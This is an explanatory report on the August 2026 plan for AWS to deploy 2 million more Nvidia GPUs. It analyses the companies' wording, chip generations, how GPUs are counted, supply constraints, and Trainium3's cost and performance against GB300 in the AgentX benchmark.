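# The August 2026 agreement to put two million more Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's cloud

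## What Amazon and Nvidia announced

On 26 August 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the chip designer Nvidia announced that AWS plans to install 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, on top of the more than 1 million it had announced in March. AWS is the part of Amazon that rents computing to other organisations. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and much of the world's AI work runs on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

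Along with the GPUs, the two companies announced projects involving general-purpose processors, memory and links for Amazon's own AI chips, networking, openly available AI models, data processing, warehouse robots, and computing for the US government. They gave a number or a date for a few of these. Others are joint work with no number or date, and some were on sale well before August.

### Renting a GPU, and what it does

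AWS owns data centres and rents out the machines in them. A customer picks a type of machine, which AWS calls an instance, and pays for the time it runs, whether an hour or a year. AWS introduced its first instances with GPUs in November 2010. Each had two Nvidia GPUs and cost $2.10 an hour, as Babcock (2010) reported in *Amazon Launches Supercomputing In The Cloud*. Amazon (2010) aimed them at organisations that found GPU computing too expensive or too awkward to set up, and required no upfront investment or long-term commitment. AWS makes the upfront investment itself by buying the chips, so in planning for 2 million of them it risks not finding enough customers to keep them rented.

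The chips in those early machines had close to 500 cores each, according to *Expanding the Cloud* (2010), a post by Amazon's technology chief on All Things Distributed. An ordinary processor (a CPU) has far fewer cores, each good at long chains of instructions where every step depends on the one before. A GPU's cores are simpler, and they do the same operation on many different numbers at once. That suits graphics, because a computer can work out one pixel without waiting for its neighbour. It also suits modern AI, where most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers call any chip built for this work an AI accelerator, a term that covers both Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Trainium, which Amazon designs for itself.

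Accelerators do two different jobs, one of which is training a model. The chips work through a huge body of data while the software compares the model's output with the output it should have given, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the next attempt is slightly closer. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow connection can delay all of them.

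Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Requests arrive unpredictably, and usually someone is waiting. Each has two stages that strain the hardware differently. The model can read a whole prompt more or less at once, which takes a lot of calculation, but it writes its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each piece. Operators therefore prefer to run the two stages on separate groups of machines. AWS now has a managed service that does this with Nvidia's software, according to a December post by Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president in charge of large-scale computing (Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*).

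Much of the talk around the agreement concerns agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent calls the model repeatedly as it plans, acts and checks the result. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that an agent probably needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using the model directly, depending on the problem. Huang's company sells the chips, and he didn't explain how he got that range. Agents also run code and search files, which is work for CPUs, so the agreement includes CPUs as well as GPUs. The announcement also mentions physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. Developers train much of it in simulation, which also runs on GPUs.

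### Chips, racks and networks

The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so builders connect many GPUs at two levels.

A scale-up network connects the accelerators within one system through very fast links. Nvidia's version is NVLink. When these links run throughout a cabinet or group of cabinets, the accelerators can work almost as one machine, which the industry calls a rack-scale system. A slower scale-out network, such as AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), joins many of these systems into a cluster. Programmers try to divide a model so that the parts that exchange the most data sit inside one scale-up system and only the lighter traffic crosses the scale-out network.

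Amazon (2023) described an instance in which NVLink joined 32 Nvidia "superchips", each a GPU and a CPU on one module, which shared up to 20 terabytes of memory. EFA connected these instances to each other at up to 400 gigabits per second per superchip. Amazon and Nvidia planned a supercomputer with this design, Project Ceiba, with 16,384 superchips, or 512 groups of 32. Nvidia's current racks each join 72 GPUs, and the newest, Vera Rubin NVL72, became generally available to rent from AWS on 1 December 2026.

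### The commitments, sorted by wording

Amazon and Nvidia put out a joint release, and Amazon also published its own account of the agreement. The verbs in Amazon's account vary a good deal from item to item.

| Standing | What it concerns | Amazon's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 2 million additional GPUs in 2027–2028 | AWS "plans to deploy" |
| Plan | AI data centres for the US government, with 100,000 GPUs | the companies "plan to build" |
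| Joint work | Servers with Vera, Nvidia's newest CPU | "are working to bring" |
| Joint work | Networking that connects GPUs for large training runs | "are also collaborating on" |
| Possibility | Nvidia's custom memory for Trainium | "would give" Trainium faster memory |
| Earlier announcement | NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use NVLink, in future Trainium chips | AWS "announced support" in 2025 |
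| Under way | Nvidia's robotics technology in Amazon's warehouses | Amazon Robotics "is integrating" |
| On sale | Nvidia's Nemotron open models on two AWS services | "are available" |
| On sale | Data processing and search indexing on GPUs | "delivers" |
| On sale | Amazon's security hardware and EFA in every Nvidia instance | "are built on" |

Only the two plans include a quantity, and only the plan for 2 million GPUs also includes a period. An outsider could in principle check that plan at the end of 2028, if AWS publishes a count. Outsiders can't check anything described as "working to" until a product appears. The memory item is weaker still, because Amazon's engineers will work with the technology but the benefit also depends on memory suppliers. Amazon listed the services already on sale, along with the robotics work, under a separate heading about what customers can use today. Those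 services show that the companies can work together, but nobody needed the August agreement to get them.

Other versions are less careful to call the deployment a plan. Amazon wrote in the summary at the top of its account that AWS "will deploy" the GPUs, but a few paragraphs later that it "plans to". On the earnings call, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that AWS "is deploying" them and "will serve" the Nemotron models, which had been on AWS since the previous December. The press went further. Tarre (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to deploy 2 million more GPUs for AI workloads*, left the word "plan" out of the opening sentence. The headline on TechRadar's *Amazon and Nvidia are dramatically expanding their AI partnership* described Amazon as "buying" the chips, and Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order* called the plan an order in its title.

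A plan to buy GPUs, unlike an order, is not necessarily a contract. AWS may well have ordered some of the 2 million, since Kress said that every major cloud company had already placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin systems. But Kress did not give the sizes of those orders, and neither Nvidia nor AWS has said how many of the 2 million AWS has ordered. Buck's December post still refers to "plans" for the 2 million, and to Nvidia and AWS "working to bring" Vera CPU servers to customers.

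### What the companies left out

The release does not include a price, a delivery schedule beyond the two calendar years, or locations more specific than AWS's "global infrastructure". It also does not mention penalties, so it is unclear what happens if Nvidia delivers late or AWS wants fewer chips.

Some of the 2 million GPUs could end up in buildings that AWS does not own, because Amazon says the infrastructure includes "AI factories". Nvidia uses that name for any data centre built for AI, but AWS also uses it for a product, introduced in December 2025, in which AWS installs and runs AI systems inside a customer's own data centre.

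The dates do not quite agree either. Kress told investors that the deployment would run from the current quarter through the second quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2029. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so that is roughly August 2026 to July 2028, starting and ending about five months earlier than in the release. Perhaps Kress was counting chips when Nvidia ships them and AWS counts them once they are running, though Kress did say "deploying". AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, kept closer to the release in a speech on 1 December, saying that AWS would deploy the GPUs "over the next two years" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

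The release also carries a notice about forward-looking statements. Listed companies include these notices because US securities law protects them from certain investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the company labelled them as forecasts and named the important factors that could make them wrong. Kress's colleague Toshiya Hari gave a similar notice at the start of the earnings call, saying that actual results may differ materially and that Nvidia takes on no duty to update its statements except where the law requires it. If AWS installs 1.5 million GPUs by the end of 2028 instead of 2 million, an investor who relied on the release would have a hard time suing over the shortfall alone.

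Amazon attached the same kind of notice to its 2010 announcement of GPU instances, which customers could rent that day, so the notice shouldn't be read as a sign of doubt. It also doesn't affect any contract AWS and Nvidia have signed in private, which may be much stricter than the public wording. A better reason for caution is that Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028, which covers the whole first year of AWS's plan.

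### Sixteen years of joint announcements

Both companies date their partnership from the $2.10 instances of 2010. Most of Amazon's customers for them worked in fields such as medical imaging, oil exploration, video processing and film-quality graphics, and the 2010 release does not mention AI.

By November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the companies' focus had shifted to AI. The partnership they announced that month at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, was for training and running large language models. Nvidia, already a supplier to AWS's data centres, would also use them, because AWS was to host Project Ceiba for Nvidia's own researchers. The companies presented Ceiba as the world's fastest GPU-powered AI supercomputer. The August 2026 plan involves about 120 GPUs for every superchip planned for Ceiba, but it covers many sites and years, while Ceiba was one machine.

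At re:Invent in December 2025, Nvidia announced that AWS was designing Trainium4, the next generation of Amazon's own accelerator, to work with NVLink and Nvidia's rack design. Until then, AWS had mostly bought Nvidia's systems and built its own alternatives alongside them.

The first large figure came in March 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference, where AWS (2026) said it would add more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs starting that year but gave no end date. A few days later, Buck told Reuters that the sales would run through 2027. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia to sell 1 million chips to Amazon by end of 2027*, also reported that the sales included networking equipment and other chips, and that the financial terms were undisclosed. The March and August plans therefore overlap in 2027, and nobody outside the companies can say how many GPUs AWS expects to add that year.

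### The day of the results

The August announcement came on the day Nvidia published its quarterly results. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July, up 106% from a year earlier, including $89.0 billion from data centres. Kress mentioned the AWS agreement in the first few minutes of the earnings call. Nvidia also forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year, and Huang said the company had never given guidance a year ahead before. A named customer with plans for 2 million GPUs makes such a forecast easier to believe. But Kress gave no revenue figure for the agreement, so investors could not work out how much of the forecast depends on it.

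Both chief executives attributed the expansion to demand. Garman said that customers want to choose their own AI tools and have them work together, and that AWS had invested to make itself the best place to run Nvidia's technology. Huang said that demand "is running ahead of every forecast" and that the expansion reflects what customers want from Nvidia on AWS. Amazon also said that demand since March had exceeded the expectations behind the first million GPUs. These statements include no figure for how far demand exceeded expectations. The closest is Kress's remark that Nvidia's chips are "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", but it describes machines already running in August 2026 and doesn't show who will rent the next 2 million.

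## Which GPUs are coming, when, and how they are counted

Amazon and Nvidia named three generations of GPU in the August agreement: Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra. They did not say how many of each AWS will install. One Rubin Ultra is rated for about seven times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as one Blackwell Ultra, so the mix affects AWS's total computing capacity far more than adding or removing a few hundred thousand GPUs would.

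### Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra

Chip makers give speeds in petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second), and a single chip has several speeds. A chip gets through more operations when each number takes up 4 bits (FP4) than when it takes up 8 (FP8), but it has to round more coarsely. Each speed can also be given as a "dense" figure, which counts every operation, or a higher "sparse" figure, which assumes that many of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

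| | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed per GPU, dense | about 5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | about 35 petaflops |
| FP4 speed per GPU | about 15 petaflops (dense) | 35 dense, 50 sparse | 100 petaflops (probably sparse) |
| Memory per GPU | up to 288 GB | 288 GB | 1 TB |
| GPUs per rack | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| On AWS | since November 2025 | since December 2026 | Nvidia launch due in second half of 2027 |

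The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's current product page. The Blackwell Ultra speeds are calculated from other figures. AWS gives 360 petaflops of dense FP8 for a rack of 72 ordinary Blackwell GPUs, or 5 petaflops each. *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (AWS, 2025) says Blackwell Ultra has 1.5 times the memory and FP4 speed of that chip but mentions no gain at FP8, which suggests that its FP8 speed is also about 5 petaflops. A figure in Wccftech supports this estimate. If a Rubin rack with 1.2 exaflops (1,200 petaflops) of FP8 is 3.3 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack, each Blackwell Ultra GPU delivers about 5 petaflops.

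AWS customers could rent Blackwell Ultra GPUs in eight-GPU machines from 18 November 2025 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available*, 2025) and in full racks two weeks later. Nvidia began production shipments of Rubin in August 2026.

Rubin Ultra doesn't exist as a product yet, and its figures may change, as Rubin's already have. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that each Rubin could read its memory at 22 terabytes per second, and Nvidia's page now gives 19.2. That speed matters for inference, where the chip repeatedly fetches the model's parameters from memory. The best public numbers for Rubin Ultra date from Nvidia's 2025 announcement, when Data Center Dynamics reported 15 exaflops of FP4 and 5 exaflops of FP8 per rack. Dividing the FP8 figure by 144 GPUs gives the speed in the table. When Nvidia showed a tray of Rubin Ultra hardware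 in 2026, Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the company had finished the design and sent it to the factory.

### The March million and the August 2 million

The March plan covers a million or more GPUs, including Blackwell and Rubin models, which AWS said it would add across its cloud regions, or groups of data centres, around the world. The August plan adds to these, bringing the total to more than 3 million GPUs by the end of 2028, and extends the range to Rubin Ultra.

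Reports that deliveries of the 2 million GPUs begin before 2027 are based only on the dates Kress gave investors, roughly August 2026 to July 2028. Nvidia's own post of 1 December gives the delivery period as 2027–2028.

The delivery dates affect which GPUs AWS gets. On the August earnings call, Nvidia forecast that Vera Rubin systems would bring in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, so any GPUs AWS received in those months were probably mostly Blackwell. Rubin Ultra GPUs could be part of the deployment for a year at most if it ends in July 2028, as Kress said, or for up to 18 months going by the release.

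### What counts as one GPU

Chip-making equipment can print only a limited area at a time, so Nvidia builds a modern data-centre GPU by joining several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package with the memory. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin have two large GPU dies in each package, and Rubin Ultra as announced has four. The table above counts packages, not individual dies.

Nvidia has not always counted GPUs this way. At its 2025 conference, Huang apologised on stage and said the company would start counting dies in its rack names, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*. A rack with 72 Rubin packages of two dies each became "NVL144". The planned Rubin Ultra rack, with 144 packages of four dies each, became "NVL576", as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains.

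By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages and launched the Rubin rack as NVL72. The old names were then reused with new meanings. "NVL144" now refers to a Rubin Ultra rack with 144 packages, and SemiAnalysis (2026) describes "NVL576" as a system spread over several racks. Anyone comparing GPU counts in articles from 2025 and 2026 can easily be off by a factor of two or four.

If the 2 million were dies, AWS would be getting 1 million packages of Blackwell Ultra or Rubin, or 500,000 of Rubin Ultra. Neither company has defined the unit, but the evidence favours packages. AWS counts eight GPUs in its eight-package Blackwell Ultra machines. On the August call, Kress said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt campus for OpenAI could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. Nvidia's product page gives a density of 40,000 Rubin packages per 100 megawatts, which works out to 1.7 million packages, or about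 3.4 million dies, for a campus of that size. Kress's figure is much closer to the package count, and it would be odd for her to use a different unit for AWS on the same call.

Small GPUs are harder to rule out of the count. Since 18 June 2026 AWS has rented out machines with up to eight RTX PRO 4500 GPUs, which suit jobs such as translation, speech recognition and game streaming, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7 instances are now generally available* (2026). These GPUs use the Blackwell design, so they fit the wording of the March plan, and AWS announced them in the same post as the first million. The August plan is less likely to include them because the RTX PRO 4500 belongs to none of the three generations in the agreement. But Amazon's account refers only to "NVIDIA GPUs", and a count that included many small ones would overstate the computing power.

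### Converting the plan into H100-equivalents

Analysts count different chips together by converting them to a common unit, usually Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The research group Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is about 1.98 petaflops, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speed because developers now rely on that format for inference and, at the major AI companies, for training.

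By this method, a Blackwell Ultra is worth about 2.5 H100s, a Rubin about 8.8 and a Rubin Ultra about 17.5. The two mixes below are invented, and each adds up to 2 million packages.

| | Older mix | Newer mix |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Rubin | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Rubin Ultra | none | 600,000 |
| **H100-equivalents** | **about 11 million** | **about 22 million** |

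The newer mix has nearly twice the computing power of the older one. The total would be about 5 million H100-equivalents if every GPU were a Blackwell Ultra and 35 million if every one were a Rubin Ultra, but neither case is realistic. The older mix probably has too many Blackwell Ultras for a plan that runs to 2028, since Huang says customers want to move to each new generation as fast as they can. The newer mix depends on Nvidia launching Rubin Ultra on time and quickly making a lot of them. The best guess seems to be something between the two mixes.

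Epoch AI cautions that its measure is based on specifications and that real performance can differ, which is an important caveat for the first Rubin machines on AWS.

### The P7 machines

AWS put two kinds of Rubin machine on sale on 1 December 2026. The P7-VeraRubin UltraServers are built around Nvidia's racks and can serve models with several trillion parameters. The smaller P7-Rubin instances are for models with up to about 1 trillion parameters. According to Buck, the UltraServers have 2.3 times the "GPU compute" of AWS's Blackwell Ultra racks, and the smaller machines have 2.6 times that of the eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra instances. The 2.3 figure matches the ratio of the dense FP4 speeds, 35 to 15, so it seems to come from specifications rather than a test.

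In his speech that day, Garman claimed that the UltraServers were 2.5 times as good at inference as the Blackwell Ultra racks and nearly twice as good at training, Haranas reported. Garman did not name the models or settings behind either figure.

Both are well below Rubin's 3.5-fold advantage in FP8 speed, and therefore in H100-equivalents. Training also depends on how fast chips can move data, and Rubin has no more memory than Blackwell Ultra, so a model that fills one rack of the older GPUs also needs a full rack of the new ones. If a Rubin trains models only twice as fast as a Blackwell Ultra, it is worth about 5 H100s for training. The older mix then falls from 11 million H100-equivalents to less than 8 million.

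Nvidia's own figures are much higher. Kress told investors that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra systems. Nvidia's product page gives a similar figure of up to 35 times, but labels it a projection and applies it only to Rubin racks paired with separate racks of inference chips called Groq 3 LPX. Buck reports a tenfold gain over Blackwell Ultra for Amazon's new Ergo model in early tests with "high interactivity", meaning each user gets answers quickly. These figures and Garman's can both be right, because a new machine can be far better at one demanding task than on average. But Garman's are more useful for estimating what 2 million GPUs can do across all of AWS's customers.

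Neither Buck nor Garman said how many Rubin GPUs are now running, and it isn't clear which plan those GPUs belong to. By the dates in the August release, they count towards the March plan's 1 million, but by Kress's dates, AWS could count them towards the August plan's 2 million. Unless AWS reports the two plans separately, outsiders will be able to check only the combined total of more than 3 million.

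Garman also said AWS had already built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs, but he gave no count for AWS or any competitor. AWS has rented out Nvidia GPUs for 16 years, including many small ones, so it could well have the most GPUs without having the most computing power.

### How much of Nvidia's output this is

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI computing capacity worldwide, from all the major chip designers, at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The older mix would equal about three quarters of that total, and the newer mix would exceed the total. These comparisons reflect how fast chips are improving as much as the size of AWS's plan.

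Nvidia's rate of production is a better comparison. The company shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65% of the total for the five companies in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came next with 976,000, and Amazon's own chips accounted for 221,000. If nearly all of Nvidia's chips were Blackwells, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million GPUs that quarter. AWS would receive 250,000 a quarter, about a fifth of that rate, if its 2 million GPUs were spread evenly over 2027 and 2028.

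An older figure gives a similar result. Jon Peddie Research reported that Nvidia was delivering more than 1,000 racks a week, apparently in mid-2025. At 72 GPUs per rack, 2 million GPUs would fill about 27,800 racks, or roughly 28 weeks of production at that rate. Both comparisons are rough. Epoch AI's estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, though it is more confident in its Nvidia numbers than in the others. AWS's share of Nvidia's output in 2027 and 2028 will probably be well under a fifth, because Nvidia has grown a lot since 2025 and expects to keep growing.

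AWS is competing for supply with other buyers whose plans are on the same scale or larger. Kress said that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, with deployments through 2030. At the densities above, that is roughly 4 to 5 million GPUs. Nvidia is also financially backing nearly 2 gigawatts, or perhaps 700,000 to 800,000 GPUs, for another AI company that Kress did not name. Adding these figures to AWS's could count the same chips twice, since an AI company can rent its GPUs from a cloud company.

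### Memory, packaging and the limits on supply

Nvidia does not expect to be able to meet all demand. Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to its business roughly doubling in the fiscal year to January 2028. Nvidia has forecast 70% growth, so it could meet about 85% of that demand. AWS could get more or less than 85% of what it wants, because Nvidia decides which customers to supply first and has not said how.

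When an analyst asked Huang to rank the shortages, he declined and said that the entire supply chain was running at full capacity. Nvidia has given the most detail about the memory shortage. Each Rubin package has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the GPU dies to shorten the distance data travels. If all 2 million GPUs were Rubins, they would need 16 million stacks. Kress described memory prices as "extreme" and still rising. Nvidia expects memory prices to reduce its gross margin from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January 2027, after which its own price increases take effect.

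The dies and the memory also have to go into one package, which takes specialised factory capacity. Most AI chips rely on CoWoS, a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats CoWoS capacity, HBM and the silicon wafers for the dies as the three inputs to follow when estimating how many AI chips the industry can make. A shortage of any one delays finished GPUs. Nvidia has tried to prevent such delays by committing to buy supplies years in advance, and Kress said the largest of those commitments fall in the first three years.

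Scarce memory also gives AWS and Nvidia a reason to favour older GPUs. A Rubin Ultra needs about three and a half times as much memory as a Rubin and, as announced, twice as many GPU dies. For 2 million GPUs, the newer mix in the table above therefore needs about 1.7 times as much memory as the older one. If memory stays short through 2027, AWS could still reach 2 million by taking more Blackwell Ultras and Rubins, but it would get much less computing power than the newer mix provides. A count published at the end of 2028 would not show the difference unless AWS also listed the models.

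## How Amazon's Trainium chips compare with Nvidia's GPUs

Trainium is an AI accelerator designed by Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary. The third generation, Trainium3, went on sale in December 2025, two weeks after AWS's first Blackwell Ultra machines. One Trainium3 has about 1.3 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, half that of a Blackwell Ultra and roughly a seventh that of a Rubin.

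The ranking is different on cost. In results that SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as GB300, which combines Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs with a CPU. Almost all of that lead comes from Trainium3's lower hourly cost.

### Inside a Trainium3

A GPU runs thousands of small strands of a program, called threads, at once. When one thread has to wait for data, the hardware switches to another. This design comes from graphics, and Nvidia has been adding specialised AI parts to it since 2017. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) lists units for multiplying tables of numbers, then a unit for moving blocks of data, then a separate store for running totals. Annapurna designed Trainium for machine learning from the start, so these functions are the core of the chip.

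Each Trainium3 has eight large cores, while a GPU has many more, smaller ones. Large cores spend less of their effort on control, according to Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*. Every core contains four engines:

- The tensor engine multiplies tables of numbers.
- The vector engine handles calculations where each result depends on several inputs, such as turning a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1.
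- The scalar engine applies a function to one number at a time.
- The fourth engine, GPSIMD, runs ordinary C++ code for anything the others can't do.

All four engines can work at once. While the tensor engine multiplies one block of numbers, the vector and scalar engines can process the previous block.

The tensor engine is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total and pass data to the next cell. This lets the chip fetch a number once and use it many times. For 8-bit numbers, the grid measures 512 by 128, or 65,536 cells, so the chip's eight cores have 524,288 cells in total. If each cell does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, Trainium3's rated 2.52 petaflops implies a clock speed of 2.4 billion cycles per second.

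The engines take their data from a small, fast memory on the chip (SRAM). In GPUs, the hardware makes much of the decision about which data to keep nearby. On Trainium, software plans the transfers. This requires less hardware and suits AI models, whose calculations are mostly predictable, but a poor plan leaves the engines idle. Chen and colleagues measured the benefit of this approach and found that Trainium3 can reach its full memory speed even with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs can't.

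Trainium3 also has dozens of cores dedicated to exchanging data with other chips. On an Nvidia GPU, the same cores calculate and communicate, so it is up to programmers to decide how many to take away from calculation. Patel and colleagues say only the most advanced users bother to do this. Trainium3 can send data directly from one chip's SRAM to another's, whereas data exchanged between GPUs has to start or end in the slower high-bandwidth memory.

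### NeuronLink

NeuronLink, Amazon's scale-up network, joined 64 chips in the largest Trainium2 system. The chips formed a 4 by 4 by 4 grid, each wired to its neighbours, so a message to a distant chip had to pass through the chips in between. This became a problem as AI companies moved to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes). Any chip may need to reach an expert on any other chip, and this traffic congests the grid.

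Trainium3 systems use switches instead, much as Nvidia's racks do. Each chip has 144 active lanes with a combined bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second in each direction. Only 16 of those lanes lead to the neighbouring rack, so programmers still try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one rack. The first switches had too few ports to connect every pair of chips directly, so a message in the 144-chip system could need four hops. AWS designed the racks to accept larger switches later. Each chip also has 16 spare lanes, which should let technicians change a faulty switch tray without stopping the rack.

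Trainium3 systems come in two main versions, each with two racks. One has 64 air-cooled chips and fits in AWS's existing buildings, and the other has 144 liquid-cooled chips. In December 2025, Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips installed in 2026 to go into the air-cooled version.

Amazon advertises the 144-chip system as having 4.4 times the computing performance of the Trainium2 system. About half of that improvement comes from increasing the number of chips from 64 to 144. Each chip is about twice as fast as its predecessor at 8-bit arithmetic.

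### Trainium3 and GB300 on paper

| | Trainium3 chip | Blackwell Ultra GPU | 144 Trainium3 chips | 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed, dense | 2.52 petaflops | about 5 | 362 | about 360 |
| FP4 speed, dense | 2.52 petaflops | about 15 | 362 | about 1,080 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory speed | 4.9 TB per second | 8 | about 706 | 576 |
| Racks | | | 2 | 1 |

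Two Trainium3s have the same memory as one Blackwell Ultra and almost exactly the same FP8 speed. 3DTested's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* reported that Amazon's system "beats" Nvidia's in FP8, but the margin is less than 1%, and Amazon's system uses twice as many chips and racks.

At FP4, Nvidia's system is three times as fast because Trainium3 gains no speed from the smaller format. Programmers can partly make up for this by storing a model's parameters in 4 bits and expanding them to 8 bits on the chip. That halves the parameter data the chip has to fetch, which helps when generating an answer but does little when processing a prompt, where arithmetic speed is the limit.

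Trainium3 also rounds 4-bit numbers more coarsely than Nvidia's GPUs do. Both store these numbers in blocks that share a scale factor. Nvidia's format uses blocks of 16 with a fairly precise factor, while Trainium3's hardware uses blocks of 32 and rounds the factor to a power of two. Developers therefore have to work harder to keep a model accurate on Trainium3.

### The AgentX test

SemiAnalysis launched AgentX in August 2026 as part of InferenceX, its public series of inference tests. Older tests typically gave a machine a single request of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) argue in *AgentX* that this poorly represents agents, which repeatedly return to the same long conversation, call tools and start helper agents. A machine that keeps its earlier work in memory can avoid reprocessing the whole conversation each time, but a test with one-off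 requests doesn't measure that advantage. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the dataset and released it publicly.

AgentX replays real coding sessions. Its first dataset had 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that the median request contained about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, and that about 44% of sessions involved helper agents. The model was GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran in FP4 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

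Serving many users at once on the same machine lowers the cost of each token but slows each user's stream. AgentX therefore compares chips over a range of speeds, where speed is measured as what 90% of users get or exceed. Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November, and they were better than those of Nvidia's GB300 throughout the range.

| Tokens per second for each user | Trainium3's tokens per dollar, relative to GB300 | Implied tokens per chip, relative to GB300 |
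|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The last column is calculated from SemiAnalysis's assumed hourly costs of $1.05 for a Trainium3 and $2.31 for a GB300 GPU. Since the GB300 costs 2.2 times as much, a Trainium3 that did as much work as a GB300 would score 2.2. At its best point the Trainium3 did about 4% more work, which is probably the lead in the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). At the slowest and fastest speeds in the table, it did about 10% less.

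Even so, it is impressive that Trainium matched a GPU with twice its FP8 speed and six times its FP4 speed. Its slower arithmetic matters less because arithmetic isn't the main limit when a model writes an answer, and much of each long input is already in memory from earlier turns, so the chip doesn't have to process it again. SemiAnalysis also credited Amazon's method of spreading a model's experts across many chips.

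Trainium3 took longer than GB300 to produce the first token. EconoTimes reported that, at peak performance, 90% of requests received their first token within 1.8 seconds on GB300 and 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. Trainium3's weakness at FP4 may be part of the reason, because reading new input takes a lot of arithmetic. The delay matters for agents because their answers are short. At 250 tokens per second, the median answer of 444 tokens takes less than two seconds to write, so a 4.5-second wait would be most of the total. Chen and colleagues still judged Trainium3 very competitive on total response time, but named the wait for the first token as something to improve.

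### From hourly cost to cost per token

The cost of a million tokens is a chip's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens, in millions, that it processes in an hour. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* gives GB300's cost as $0.10 per million tokens at 246 tokens per second for each user. At $2.31 an hour, that implies:

- GB300: $2.31 ÷ $0.10 = 23.1 million tokens per hour, or about 6,400 per second from each GPU.
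- Trainium3, with 4% more: 24.0 million tokens per hour, and $1.05 ÷ 24.0 = about $0.044 per million.

The GB300 figure is rounded and dates from a few months before Amazon's submission, so the Trainium3 result is only approximate. Both costs are far below what AI companies charge, almost certainly because these costs are calculated over every token the chip handles, including input it has already processed. On this basis, a median AgentX request would cost about 1.4 cents on GB300 and 0.6 cents on Trainium3.

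Serving each user faster makes each token much more expensive. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the same GB300 system costs about $0.02 per million tokens at 104 tokens per second per user and $0.04 at 140. An operator could save more by slowing the service down than by changing chips.

The result also depends heavily on the hourly costs, which are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a large cloud company pays to own and run each chip. Trainium3 would lose its whole advantage at the best point if it cost $2.39 an hour. An error that large seems unlikely, because Amazon pays its suppliers directly and avoids Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. Annapurna also saves money on parts, for example by mounting the chip on a cheaper base than the silicon one that many accelerators use. As Amazon buys more switches from one supplier, Astera Labs, it also gets the right to buy shares in that company at a fixed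 low price. Patel and colleagues valued this at a discount of about 23% in September 2025.

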